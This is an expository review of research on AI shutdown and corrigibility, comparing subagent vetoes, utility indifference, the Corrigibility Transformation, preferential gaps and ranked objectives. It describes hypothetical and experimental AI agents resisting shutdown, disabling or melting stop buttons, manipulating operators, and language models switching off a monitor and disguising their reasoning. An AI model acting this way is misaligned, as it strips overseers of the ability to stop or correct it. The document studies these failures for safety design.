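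One commenter suggested keeping inaction as the default and adding a second action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent an extra point, so that it would have something to gain from a deal. Another thought choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

A default that scores very badly is also dangerous, because the veto only protects the shutdown subagent from plans that are worse than the default. Suppose the agent is running a plant where doing nothing would cause an accident that scores −2,000 under U_S. The shutdown subagent might then accept the software that ignores the button, because its score of −1,000 is better than the default.

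Even with a good default, the subagents have to divide the gains. Suppose some quicker software fails to stop one time in 2,000. The shutdown subagent's expected utility from it is about 0.5, which is less than 1 but more than the default's 0. Whether it can hold out for the safer software depends on its bargaining power. Wentworth and Lorell would probably give most of the power to the task subagent, so that people can see what the system does when it mostly pursues U_N. In dividing the power, the designers in effect decide how much risk of a failed shutdown to accept in exchange for more work.

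It isn't clear that they can allocate this power at all. A commenter pointed out that a subagent with a real veto could demand an equal share of the gains and threaten to block everything else. The commenter listed three possible fixes, with doubts about each:

- Giving the subagents different amounts of computing power would make the bargaining more chaotic.
- Vetoes that work only some of the time would weaken the protection against unsafe successors, and the threats would remain.
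- Designers could make the subagents expect threats to fail, but these fixed expectations might lead the agent to misjudge similar systems in the outside world.

Another commenter worried that the veto would rule out investment. Suppose the default earns 0 at every step, and investing loses 1 at the first step and earns 10 at each later one. A subagent that is certain of shutdown at the second step expects only the loss. The reply was that the shutdown subagent need not count that loss, since it has a different utility function. That is correct if U_S scores only how safely the agent stops, so the designers must keep ordinary losses out of U_S.

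A plan is more likely to be vetoed as the number of subagents grows. For a button that people could press at any step, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each possible time of the first press, plus one for no press. They suggest extending this to other instructions, with one subagent for each sequence of instructions that people might give. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a plan, the plan would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. Subagents that assume neighbouring press times would presumably agree on most things, as one commenter noted, so the problem is worse for unrelated instructions than for a button.

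### The button and the people around it

The shutdown subagent protects the agent's ability to stop, but not the button. In its model, the button is pressed whatever happens, even if the agent has removed it, so it would not veto the removal, as the discussion under the post confirms. If melting the button for copper adds 0.01 to U_N, the scores are 10.01 and 1, and both subagents accept.

Both subagents have a reason to protect the wire from the button to the agent. If the agent removes it, then in the shutdown subagent's model somebody has pressed the button and the machines carry on, which scores −1,000. They both want an accurate reading, because each is sure that the button will be in the state it prefers. The designers therefore have to choose carefully where to intervene. If they set the signal inside the agent's computer instead of the button, neither subagent has a reason to protect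 the wire. A commenter predicted that copies of the agent would then lack the part that transmits the signal.

The critic who gave the three scenarios also predicted that the subagents would want to lock the button in a vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people nearby. They have bet everything on its position, and people could cut the wires or block the camera's view. The proposal doesn't specify what the subagents' models contain once the button is gone, and that determines whether the agent would guard the button this way or melt it. Either way, people couldn't press it. Intervening on whether people *try* to press the button, as the forum post *Stop button* does, might give the shutdown subagent a reason to keep it within reach.

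The operators are not a party to the bargain between the subagents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if the agent's actions killed its operators as a side effect, it wouldn't particularly care. Deceiving them is also acceptable to the agent, as long as it helps with the task and doesn't make stopping harder. Everitt commented that the proposal seems closely related to causal indifference. *Human Control* gives an example of an agent that manipulates a person out of asking for shutdown, and this seems to apply here too. The task subagent gains from the manipulation, and the shutdown subagent loses nothing because it assumes the shutdown button is pressed anyway.

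Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of their claim that the agent won't try to influence the button, because the agent might make bets with outsiders who model the button correctly. A simple reward would be enough to make it try. Suppose a competitor offers 1 unit of U_N if the agent talks its operators into wanting a shutdown. The task subagent then expects 11 units instead of 10, because in its model the operators' wishes don't affect the button. The shutdown subagent has no objection if the conversation doesn't interfere with stopping.

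### Keeping the arrangement in place

The veto gives each subagent a motive to get rid of the other. Wentworth and Lorell list "subagent break out" among the unsolved problems: a subagent might act on the world independently instead of negotiating. A commenter predicted that the subagents would try to murder each other before anyone pressed the button, and doubted that the balance would last if one became much more intelligent than the other.

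The subagents could also agree to a successor that undoes the design. Another commenter imagined a contract under which the successor checks the button once, in the first round, and then permanently serves whichever subagent the button's state favors. The button would probably still be unpressed then, so the successor would pursue U_N and eventually destroy the button. This doesn't matter in the two-step model, because there is only one chance to press. In the longer version, the subagent that assumes a first press at step 5 should veto the contract, since the successor would ignore that press.

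After a real press, the task subagent's model still has the button up, while its observations show it down. One commenter asked how a subagent can go on reasoning with such a contradiction. The reply, offered as only part of the answer, was that every agent using causal decision theory plans with a model it knows to be altered. No one in the discussion explains how to stop an agent that can edit itself from correcting the assumption that the button is up, a problem one commenter counted among the central ones.

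The assumption also makes the agent lose bets to anyone who knows that the button goes down when people press it. One suggested patch is a third subagent that uses the true probabilities and tries only to make money from the other two on the agent's internal betting market. Its trades would pull the agent's odds towards the real ones. But a trader that has bet on a press may have a reason to cause one, and the suggestion came with an admission that it might reintroduce the incentive to influence the button.

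Another commenter proposed replacing the subagents with a single agent that accepts only actions that beat the default under both expected utilities, each calculated with its own assumption about the button. There would then be no subagents to break out or make threats. The designers would still have to choose the default and a rule for picking among the actions that pass.

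## Naming the shutdown event and training an agent to be indifferent

Wentworth and Lorell's subagents protect the shutdown button's wire only if their designers define a press as the button going down. Every design that scores worlds differently with and without a press depends on how its designers define one. People care about whether somebody has decided to stop the agent, but the formulas are written in terms of an event that usually accompanies that decision.

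### What counts as a press

Soares and colleagues define a button press as a subset of the agent's possible observations, and the agent follows U_S if its observation falls in that subset. Armstrong's 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, uses a physical event, the measurement X that sets off the explosives. Designers could also use a variable in the agent's own model of the world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does this to represent whether the button works, with a term that is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over the states the agent considers possible.

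The table shows when each definition would register a press.

| What happens | Observation | Physical event | Variable in the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody fakes the stop signal | yes | no, but the agent may be fooled | yes, if the agent believes it |
| An operator presses the button, but a cut wire blocks the signal | no | yes, though the agent may never know | only if the agent finds out |
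| An operator uses a second button, installed later | only if it sends the same signal | no | only if the variable covers it |
| The agent's model changes as it learns | as before, while its sensors stay the same | as before, but the agent has to find the event in its new model | uncertain, because the variable's meaning may change |

The definition of a press also affects what the agent has reason to do. The 2015 agent that may get control of a steel mill averages about 18 over the unpressed cases, because alarmed operators usually press the button if it gets the mill. If a press is an observation, cutting the wire makes every case unpressed and raises the average to 55, as long as operators do nothing else when the button fails. The agent would therefore give up almost 37 units to cut the wire. If a press is the button going down, cutting the wire doesn't change which cases count, so the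 agent gains nothing by cutting it but also has no reason to repair it if it breaks.

Holtman's signed messages handle a cut wire by making the agent treat a missing message as a press of the shutdown button. The drawback is that any fault in the line stops the agent, even if nobody decided to stop it.

Biyani and colleagues tested fake signals on language models by hiding a stop request in files and query results the models read while working, 32 times for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times and Grok 4.6 stopped 15 times, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did. But Qwen also ignored 47.5% of genuine requests on the same benchmark when it had no way to check who had sent them. Giving the models a signature to check reduced that rate to 11.7% for Qwen and from 23% to 0% for Fable 5, though it didn't help DeepSeek V4 Pro. A signature shows only that the sender had the key, so anyone who stole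 the key could still stop the agent.

The compensation covers only the first button, so if the operators add a switch that cuts the agent's power, the agent still has its ordinary reasons to disable that switch. Thorstad writes instead about a "shutdown request", which need not come through a button. That covers the switch too, but designers still have to specify what counts as a request and who may make one.

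### Letting the AI sort the possible worlds

Armstrong's main worry about letting the AI sort possible worlds by their history up to X is that the AI would be improving itself and its view of the world at the same time.

Armstrong's safeguard is a test that people can run if the AI later rewrites its utility function. The procedure that turns the original function *u* into the shifted function *v* leaves *v* unchanged when applied again, so people can apply it to the new function and see whether that also stays the same. Armstrong expects that the AI will normally choose a replacement that passes, unless it has an outside reason not to, such as another agent that threatens to blow up AIs with functions of this kind.

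He concedes that this expectation could be wrong, and that the AI could pass the check while defeating its purpose. The filter adjusts utilities only in worlds where X happens. Suppose the measurement is due at noon, and the shifted function values both results at 10. The AI rewrites its function so that escaping before noon, in a world where nobody makes the measurement, is worth 20. The two results are still worth 10 each, so the filter does not change the new function, but the AI now has a reason to escape before noon.

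The sorting also has to change as the AI learns. Armstrong proved that the AI can safely start with rough groups and refine them later, but the proof assumes that the probability of X doesn't depend on what happened before it. If a better model reveals a pattern in X, the averages that people were using as a check may no longer match, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

### What counts as shutting down

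Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can list the final actions that amount to a shutdown. This is easy for an agent that runs on one computer and has hardly affected the outside world, since it can save its state to disk and turn off the power. They give a harder case, an agent that has started to construct a building. If the agent lets go of all its heavy machinery as soon as the order arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. A rule that it must first dispose of dangerous materials is open to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the agent satisfies the wording of a goal in a way nobody intended.

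Yudkowsky's wiki article, also called *Utility indifference*, describes the aim as having the agent halt its current tasks with as little further impact as possible, then enter a state where it no longer optimises anything. On the building site, it isn't obvious what "little impact" means. A half-built wall may be more dangerous than a finished one, so the agent might have to keep building to stop safely. Designers also have to avoid rewarding the agent for staying off, because it might then try to prevent anyone from restarting it.

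The compensation term makes mistakes in U_S harder to notice, because an agent with a badly written U_S behaves exactly like one with a good U_S until somebody presses the button. The designers would therefore find the mistake only during a drill or an emergency.

Even for software agents, people and systems can differ on what counts as stopping. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as compliant only if the model chose the action "terminate". In the sessions with real developers, the model agreed to stop in 18.5% of the non-compliant replies but chose the action for postponing shutdown. When told to stop because it had nearly used up its token budget, Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

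### Errors in the compensation term

Even when both events are well defined, the agent's designers need a value for *f*, which compares the agent's results with and without a press. Only one of these results occurs on any occasion, so the designers have to estimate the other.

In theory, the agent can't regard the compensation as wrong, because Armstrong's post *Indifference and compensatory rewards* defines it by the agent's own valuation. A trained system is different if a separate program estimates the compensation and training then reinforces whatever behaviour earned the most reward.

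Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 6, and there is an even chance of a press. The correct *f* is 4. If the estimate is 4.5, a press is worth 10.5 and leaving the button alone is worth 10.25 on average, so the agent gains by forcing a press if doing so loses less than 0.25 in U_N. If the estimate is 3.5, a press is worth 9.5 and leaving the button alone is worth 9.75 on average, so the agent gains by blocking the button if doing so loses less than 0.25. In general, an error of *e* makes it worthwhile to sacrifice up to *e* times the change in the probability of a press.

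The table shows how accurate the estimate has to be if manipulation changes that probability by one half.

| U_N lost through manipulation | Largest safe error in *f* | Error as a share of the value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

As with a fixed score for shutdown, the better the agent is at influencing people, the smaller the margin for error.

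Errors also matter more when the agent has more options. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest overestimate will typically be about 1.6. Training would favour that plan and anything that made a press more likely after it.

Collecting better data is awkward because the estimate is most uncertain after actions that nearly always lead to a press. The trainers could get some from the signal that fails one time in a hundred. If results typically vary by about 5 units, they need around 2,500 failed presses to estimate the average to within about 0.1, or about 250,000 presses in total. After a failed press, the agent carries on even though people have told it to stop, so the trainers would want to collect this data in a simulation.

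The estimate, like a fixed score for shutdown, would go out of date as the agent improves, so the trainers would also have to update it.

### Learners that need no compensation

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that some reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards by trial and error, don't learn to avoid or seek interruptions. One is Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that it will always act as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a corridor leads to a prize worth 50, but people override the learner there so often that it collects only 25 on average. Q-learning still values the corridor at 50, so it gains nothing by disabling the override. Sarsa, a similar method that learns from the actions it actually takes, may come to value the corridor at 25 and avoid it, although a simple change to the method prevents this. In Armstrong's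 terms, interruption changes what a Q-learner does but not its reward function or estimates, so the correct compensation is zero. The result doesn't extend to evolutionary methods, which keep whichever behaviour scores best overall. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that these methods try to disable the off-switch. The result also doesn't extend to agents that understand shutdown. Yudkowsky's article attributes it to "a particular kind of blindness", since a Q-learner can't represent being interrupted. An agent that can work out that shutdown means fewer paperclips has the usual reason to resist.

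### The Corrigibility Transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* is meant for agents that do understand shutdown. The method has four steps:

1. Add a choice to every action, so that the agent can either accept or refuse any update that arrives while it acts. Refusing is free.
2. Estimate Q, the total reward that the agent would earn under its original goal if it took the action, refused updates and went on pursuing that goal.
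3. Pay the agent Q as soon as it has chosen the action, before it carries it out. Add a bonus, δ, if it chose to accept updates.
4. Make the agent care only about this payment and ignore later ones.

The reward for an action *a* in a situation *s* is therefore

R(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(*s*, *a*, refuse) if it doesn't.

The agent loses nothing by refusing an update, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking updates in other ways. Q is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, so the bonus determines which it chooses. Because the agent receives its reward early, it can't increase that reward by tampering with its goal while it acts.

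An error in Q does less harm here than an error in *f*, because accepting shutdown beats refusing it by δ whatever the error. A large enough error can still make the agent take the wrong route. The robot whose direct path is worth 10 and whose detour to disable shutdown requests is worth 9 will take the detour if it underestimates the direct path by more than 1.

Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal performs the same as one with the original goal until somebody first requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that the world reacts to an action in the same way regardless of the goal behind it. The second assumption resembles one of Holtman's. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better, as measured by the original goal, when the agent keeps its goal through every update.

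However, the agent still chooses its actions as if nobody could change its goal. Hudson notes that it has no incentive to avoid blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting an update channel loses the agent at least a little value. That doesn't help if the agent gains overall from the disruption. If melting the button for its copper raises the value of the project from 10 to 10.01, the agent melts it. It also writes the construction software that ignores the button, unless designers add Hudson's extension, which penalises actions that create agents without the same property by more than the difference between the best and worst values of Q. Designers need a list of such actions. Hudson suggests that for now it could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal, which would leave out writing ordinary control software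 for cranes.

#### The gridworld tests

Hudson's first experiment adapts an environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the original, a simulated robot crosses a small grid to reach a target, and one square on the way stops it half the time unless it first takes a detour to press a button. Leike and colleagues found that two standard learning agents couldn't solve their set of safety problems satisfactorily. Hudson uses two such squares, each of which requests shutdown 90% of the time. The agent should accept requests from one, the official channel, and may disable the other.

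In the second experiment, the agent collects fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, its operators usually send a new goal that rewards only ripe fruit. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the agent accepted the shutdown or the new goal.

| Training method | Shutdown | New goal, plenty of fruit | New goal, little fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
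| Small reward for accepting | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Large reward for accepting | 9.4 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| No ability to refuse | 0.0 | 30.0 | 64.5 |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89.1 | 97.7 | 95.0 |

Since requests arrive only 90% of the time, the shutdown figure of 89.1% is close to the maximum. The agents that couldn't refuse found ways around the requests. In the first experiment, they disabled the official channel in 62.5% of runs. In the second, where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, while the agents with the ordinary reward picked 7.82.

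The comparison with the agent trained on large rewards is less informative. In the first experiment, that agent could earn 128 points for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, so its best policy was to accept. Hudson had started all the agents with a practice phase in which they always refused, and this one probably didn't train for long enough to unlearn this. Hudson also predicted that it would go back and forth to trigger a shutdown request, but it never did.

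### Agents without a written utility function

Language-model agents don't contain a function U_N that designers could add a compensation term to. They are networks with billions of trained parameters, and they may not weigh outcomes consistently. Hudson argues that training on the transformed reward would probably still encourage such agents to accept updates, because that reward is always higher for accepting than for refusing. Hudson hasn't trained a language model this way and has tried only a prompt.

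In that experiment, three language models were told to cheat on programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When they could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73.4% of runs. When Hudson replaced their goal with a version of the transformation, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. But the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". The result therefore shows that they could follow a slightly odd instruction, but not that they had no motive to avoid the monitor.

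*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, which alters a small language model's internal activity as it runs. The aim is to shift the model's choices from "keep" to "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios without changing its answers to other questions. The paper notes that choosing "keep" doesn't show that a model has a goal of preserving itself. A model that favours "stop" isn't indifferent either, and if it could influence its operators, a strong enough preference for stopping might lead it to seek shutdown. Other researchers have trained small gridworld agents to have no preference between shutdown times, following Thornley's proposal.

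Current models' behaviour also doesn't fit the theory neatly. An agent that resists because it expects to lose something should resist more when it has more to lose. On one of Biyani and colleagues' software benchmarks, resistance did rise over the course of a session, from 0.3% to 1.2%, as the models got closer to finishing. On the other, it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. Resistance also depended on wording. In the sessions with developers, models ignored 2.7% of plain orders to stop but only 0.3% of messages saying that somebody had cancelled the task.

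Trainers could still apply compensation to a language model's rewards. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point if its program passes the tests, which happens 60% of the time, and nothing if it stops on request. Training then favours carrying on. If the trainers give 0.6 points for every run in which the agent stops on request, stopping and carrying on earn the same on average. But the agent loses 0.3 points by stopping on an easy task with a 90% chance of success, and gains 0.4 by stopping on a hard task with a 20% chance. An agent that can recognise hard tasks may learn to put off stopping on easy ones and to provoke stop requests on hard ones. This is the same mistake as using one shift for AIs with and without a backup copy, and the trainers could avoid it only by estimating the agent's chance of success separately for each task and each stage of the work.

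## Rival proposals and the dispute over what indifference achieved

Compensation works only if its designers get an exact number right, and several researchers have looked for designs that don't need one.

### Three theorems about preferences

Thornley proved three theorems about how an agent treats the button, given how it compares its options, some of which are gambles. The theorems require only that the agent make these comparisons, not that it maximise expected utility.

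In his First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose a press is 50% likely if it leaves the button alone, 10% likely if it tries to prevent one and 90% likely if it tries to cause one, and its choice affects nothing else. If the agent prefers what follows when nobody presses, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The proof needs six conditions:

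1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.
4. If two results are equally good, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
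6. If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a better chance of getting X instead of Y, and the reverse also holds.

The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. It keeps conditions 1 and 5 and adds completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and prefers more facts to fewer for a given shutdown time. If it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 2 with a late one, it must prefer 4 with an early shutdown to 2 with a late one. Each late result can therefore tie with at most one early result, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to influence the button.

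The First Theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by manipulating the button. The Third Theorem instead assumes that the agent is patient, meaning it is willing to give up something now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it has an idle day before shutdown. If it expects to discover 50 facts today and then be shut down, but could spend today preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts tomorrow, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more. Designers can't solve this by making the agent impatient, because an agent that ignores the future is not very useful.

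To be sure that an agent won't manipulate its button, designers must be sure that it breaks at least one of the conditions. Thornley looks for one that a useful agent could break safely. Training the agent to dislike manipulation would break condition 3, but nobody could be confident that the dislike was general or strong enough. For example, an agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy. Armstrong's compensated agents break condition 1, because their score for shutting down depends on what else they could have done. Thornley sees some promise in this approach, but he points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found and chooses to focus on breaking the completeness condition instead.

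### Gaps in place of exact indifference

Indifference between two options ends when one of them improves. If an agent is indifferent between earning $2 before an early shutdown and $5 before a late one, it prefers earning $6 before a late shutdown to $2 before an early one, so it has a reason to delay shutdown once the sixth dollar becomes available. The compensation term handles this by raising the score for shutdown to match.

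A preferential gap doesn't need this adjustment. An agent with a gap between two options prefers neither, and still prefers neither after one of them gets slightly better. For example, somebody who can't choose between teaching and carpentry may still be unable to choose if the carpentry job pays another $100 a year. Thornley wants agents to have a gap between any two outcomes with different shutdown times, and ordinary preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time.

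Thornley needs a further rule for gambles. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one, the agent must prefer it. In his example, an agent that leaves the shutdown button alone earns $1 in the first step and has a 10% chance of staying on to earn another $2. An agent that blocks the button earns nothing in the first step but has a 90% chance of staying on to earn $2. Blocking is worth $1.80 on average and leaving the button alone is worth $1.20, so an ordinary money-maximiser blocks it. His agent instead compares the two options for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone earns $1 instead of nothing if shutdown comes early, and $3 instead of $2 if it comes late, so the agent leaves it alone.

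To train such agents, Thornley would reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time. The agent goes through the same environment many times without remembering earlier runs, and each repeated choice of "early" or "late" earns less than the one before. Its best policy is to choose between them at random and earn as much as it can in either case. Thornley takes the random choice as a sign that the agent has no preference about shutdown times. He considers the tests on small gridworld agents promising, but they are weak evidence about a system that understands shutdown, because such a system could choose at random in training for some other reason.

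The gap also doesn't give the agent a reason to look after its button. If repairing a worn wire would reduce the agent's earnings by a cent no matter when shutdown occurs, the rule for gambles forbids the repair. If melting the button for copper would earn an extra cent no matter when shutdown occurs, the rule requires the agent to melt it.

### An agent whose goal is to shut down

Designers could also drop the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is shutdown. People make such an agent useful by keeping shutdown out of reach until the agent has done some work.

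For example, people could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only if someone cracks its cryptographic codes, and offer the agent access to the button as a reward for completing tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it can open the safe and switch itself off, so the button acts as a tripwire for that dangerous ability. For an agent they want to keep confined, people could put the button just outside its locked room.

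Goldstein and Robinson see two other advantages. Trainers can reward an agent for pressing a button, but would find it much harder to train in the exact balance of goals that indifference requires. A shutdown-seeking agent also has less reason to keep making sure that it has succeeded. An agent that wants 1,000 paperclips may never be completely certain that it has made them, so it can always use more resources to check. A shutdown-seeking agent knows that it hasn't succeeded while it is still thinking, and it can't do anything more once it has shut down.

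The obvious danger is that the agent will manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people can learn from such failures. If an agent meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures instead, its operators can shut it down and change its successor's environment. For instance, they could punish bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, in which the agent has too little computing power to cause trouble but isn't fully off. This answer is reasonable for disturbing pictures but much weaker for an agent whose quickest route to shutdown is an act that people can't undo, such as an attack on a power grid, because they may not get a second attempt.

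The agent may also resist having its goal changed, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, so it isn't corrigible in the sense that Soares and colleagues intended. Goldstein and Robinson expect the agent to build safe subagents because it will worry, as people do, that its creations might turn out badly. But an agent that expects to be shut down before that happens has little reason to care what its subagents do, as long as they don't delay its shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using these agents only to test a development process, and then building agents with other goals. This would avoid the manipulation of customers, but the agents in use would lack the tripwire.

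### Safety objectives that outrank the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps expected-utility maximisation but gives the agent five separate objectives. In descending order of weight, they are waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for breaching any of the other four.

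Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. The other weights could be 100 for waiting for approval, 43 for switch access, 42 for truthfulness and 41 for side effects. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so acting without approval loses 200 points. The agent could gain at most 43 + 84 + 41 + 20 = 188 on the other four objectives, so it waits. A side effect of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 loses 20.5 points, slightly more than the 20 the agent could gain on the task. A side effect of 0.4 loses only 16.4, which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh. Nayebi suggests rounding small side effects up, so designers have to choose the step size.

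The agent's guarantee depends on it asking for approval before every action. An agent that runs construction machinery might need thousands of approvals a day. Operators who approved actions without reviewing them would keep the formal guarantee but lose most of its benefit.

The switch-access objective also falls short of maintenance, because it penalises any change the agent's action makes to the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the switch has a 60% chance of working and a repair would raise this to 99%. The agent would lose about 17 points for making the repair, so it would do so only if the repair also helped the task by more than that. Nayebi designed the objective this way so that the agent would not keep accumulating control over the switch, but a penalty only for making the switch less reliable would fit the goal of maintenance better.

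For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets all the 2015 conditions except the one about successors. If the system has learned its objectives imperfectly, the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors. The theorem for longer tasks assumes that the agent counts each step γ times as much as the one before, and that every safety margin is larger than 2*W*γ/(1 − γ). Here *W* is the sum of all the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its highest possible score. The margin for side effects can't be larger than that objective's own weight, and *W* is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of the same reward now, so the theorem covers only the impatient agents that Thornley considers barely useful.

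The theorem covers successors by assuming that every agent the system creates has the same objectives. Nayebi proves that if an attacker rewrites those objectives, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, though auditors can check its behaviour for a limited number of steps.

### Averaging over present and future goals

An agent might accept a change of goal more readily if it already took its future goal into account when making decisions. In a draft paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies an idea from Richard Pettigrew's book on choices that change what a person values. The agent scores each option by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it would have later.

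Suppose an agent has made 500 paperclips and can make 500 more if it keeps its goal. If it lets people switch it to staples, it will make 500 staples instead, and its new utility function will count each staple as 10. Keeping its goal is worth 1,000 by either function. Switching is worth 500 by the old function and 5,000 by the new one, or 2,750 on average, so the agent accepts the switch.

It would also try to cause the switch, or to get people to give it 10 points for each paperclip. Goldstein's remedy is to give less weight to more generous utility functions. The agent is indifferent to the staple goal if its present function has a weight of about 0.89. If staples scored 100 each, that function would need a weight of about 0.99. If they scored 1 each, the switch would be worth 500 under both functions, and no weighting could make the agent accept it. The designers therefore have to offer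 a more generous goal and then calculate a weight that cancels the attraction, which is the same calculation that compensation requires.

Goldstein's other remedy uses the average only for actions that take little effort. The agent can then easily accept an offer but gains nothing from a long campaign to obtain one. He concedes that the agent might divide such a campaign into many small steps. He also argues that indifference has to be worked out again for each new goal, whereas averaging is general. This is true of the shutdown formula, but Armstrong's correction for a change of goal already works for any replacement goal.

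Deference can also come from uncertainty. Stuart Russell proposes agents that try to satisfy human preferences without being sure what those preferences are. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to people, and a person who can stop it judges correctly 98% of the time. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and letting the person decide is worth 4.8, so the agent defers. If it later becomes 99% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring about 9.7, so it no longer defers. Goldstein also cites an objection from MIRI that such an agent would do better to go on observing people than to let them switch it off. He adds that if designers could reliably give an AI the goal of satisfying human preferences, they would already have solved most of the safety problem.

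### The designs on the same tests

| Design | Stops when told | Leaves the button alone | Maintains it | Bets sensibly | Stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 compensation | yes | no, if it can tie a press to bad luck | no | no | yes, until a press |
| Button set from outside | yes | mostly, but it may manipulate people | maintains its ability to stop, but not the button | no | yes |
| Preferential gaps | has no reason to pay to resist | yes, if tampering loses it something and it can't manage the news | no | no | yes, if training works |
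| Shutdown as the only goal | yes | no | only until it has stopped | risks anything for a better chance of shutdown | only while people control access to shutdown |
| Ranked objectives | yes | yes | avoids damage, but has a reason not to repair it | yes, within the safety limits | only with constant approval |
| Averaged goals | if the shutdown goal scores high enough | no, unless the weights are exact | only if it gains from the change | yes | yes, unless it pursues easier goals |
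| Uncertainty about human goals | while it is unsure | while it can learn from people | while it is unsure | yes | yes, if it can learn what people want |

Several of these entries follow from the definitions rather than from experiments. The two-subagent design does about as well as setting the button from outside and adds the protection of a veto. Ranked objectives seem to avoid Audere's impossibility result because the agent is averse to interfering with the switch, rather than indifferent to it, and will give up task utility to avoid interfering. Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties because an agent can look for loopholes in how the penalties are defined. Nayebi's design has the same problem with its definitions of truth and side effects, although requiring approval for each action leaves the agent less room to exploit them.

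### Whether indifference solved the problem or moved it

Soares and colleagues regarded their problem as unsolved in 2015, and *Utility indifference* also calls it open. According to that article, Armstrong's report made the problem precise but did not solve it.

Holtman gives more credit to the later work. In a comment on Goldstein's draft, he described the conditions as the 2015 paper's main historical contribution and its design as a failed attempt, but he considered the 2017 design by Armstrong and O'Rourke correct. The 2017 design makes an agent indifferent to a change of goal, although the agent has no reason to keep the correction in its own program.

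A commenter on *Utility indifference* questioned its aim. The commenter thought the motive for studying corrigibility was an intuition that it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet understood, and that indifference dealt with only some symptoms of lacking that humility. The commenter also expected two more natural approaches to work if researchers solved the rest of the control problem: a principled treatment of uncertainty about values, and an agent that adopts its users' preferences about shutdown.

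The comment is right that an indifferent agent does not account for the possibility that its goal is wrong. It keeps pursuing U_N until somebody presses the button, even if its operators look worried. But the commenter's alternatives depend on solving the rest of the control problem, and people need the button most if they have failed to do that. Indifference is therefore still worthwhile if it works without that solution.

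The argument resumed in September 2025, when *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reposted material from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The material describes workshops where mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, tried to design an AI that would let people switch it between two utility functions, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". It compares one failed idea to an AI that thinks a button press is impossible, and so has a reason to terrify its user after every setback.

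One reader thought about this for a few minutes and found what seemed a good design, then learned it was close to Armstrong's. In the reader's example, Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device estimates how long each journey would take from where Bob is and adjusts his pay to make up the difference. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral is 30, he gets an extra £10.

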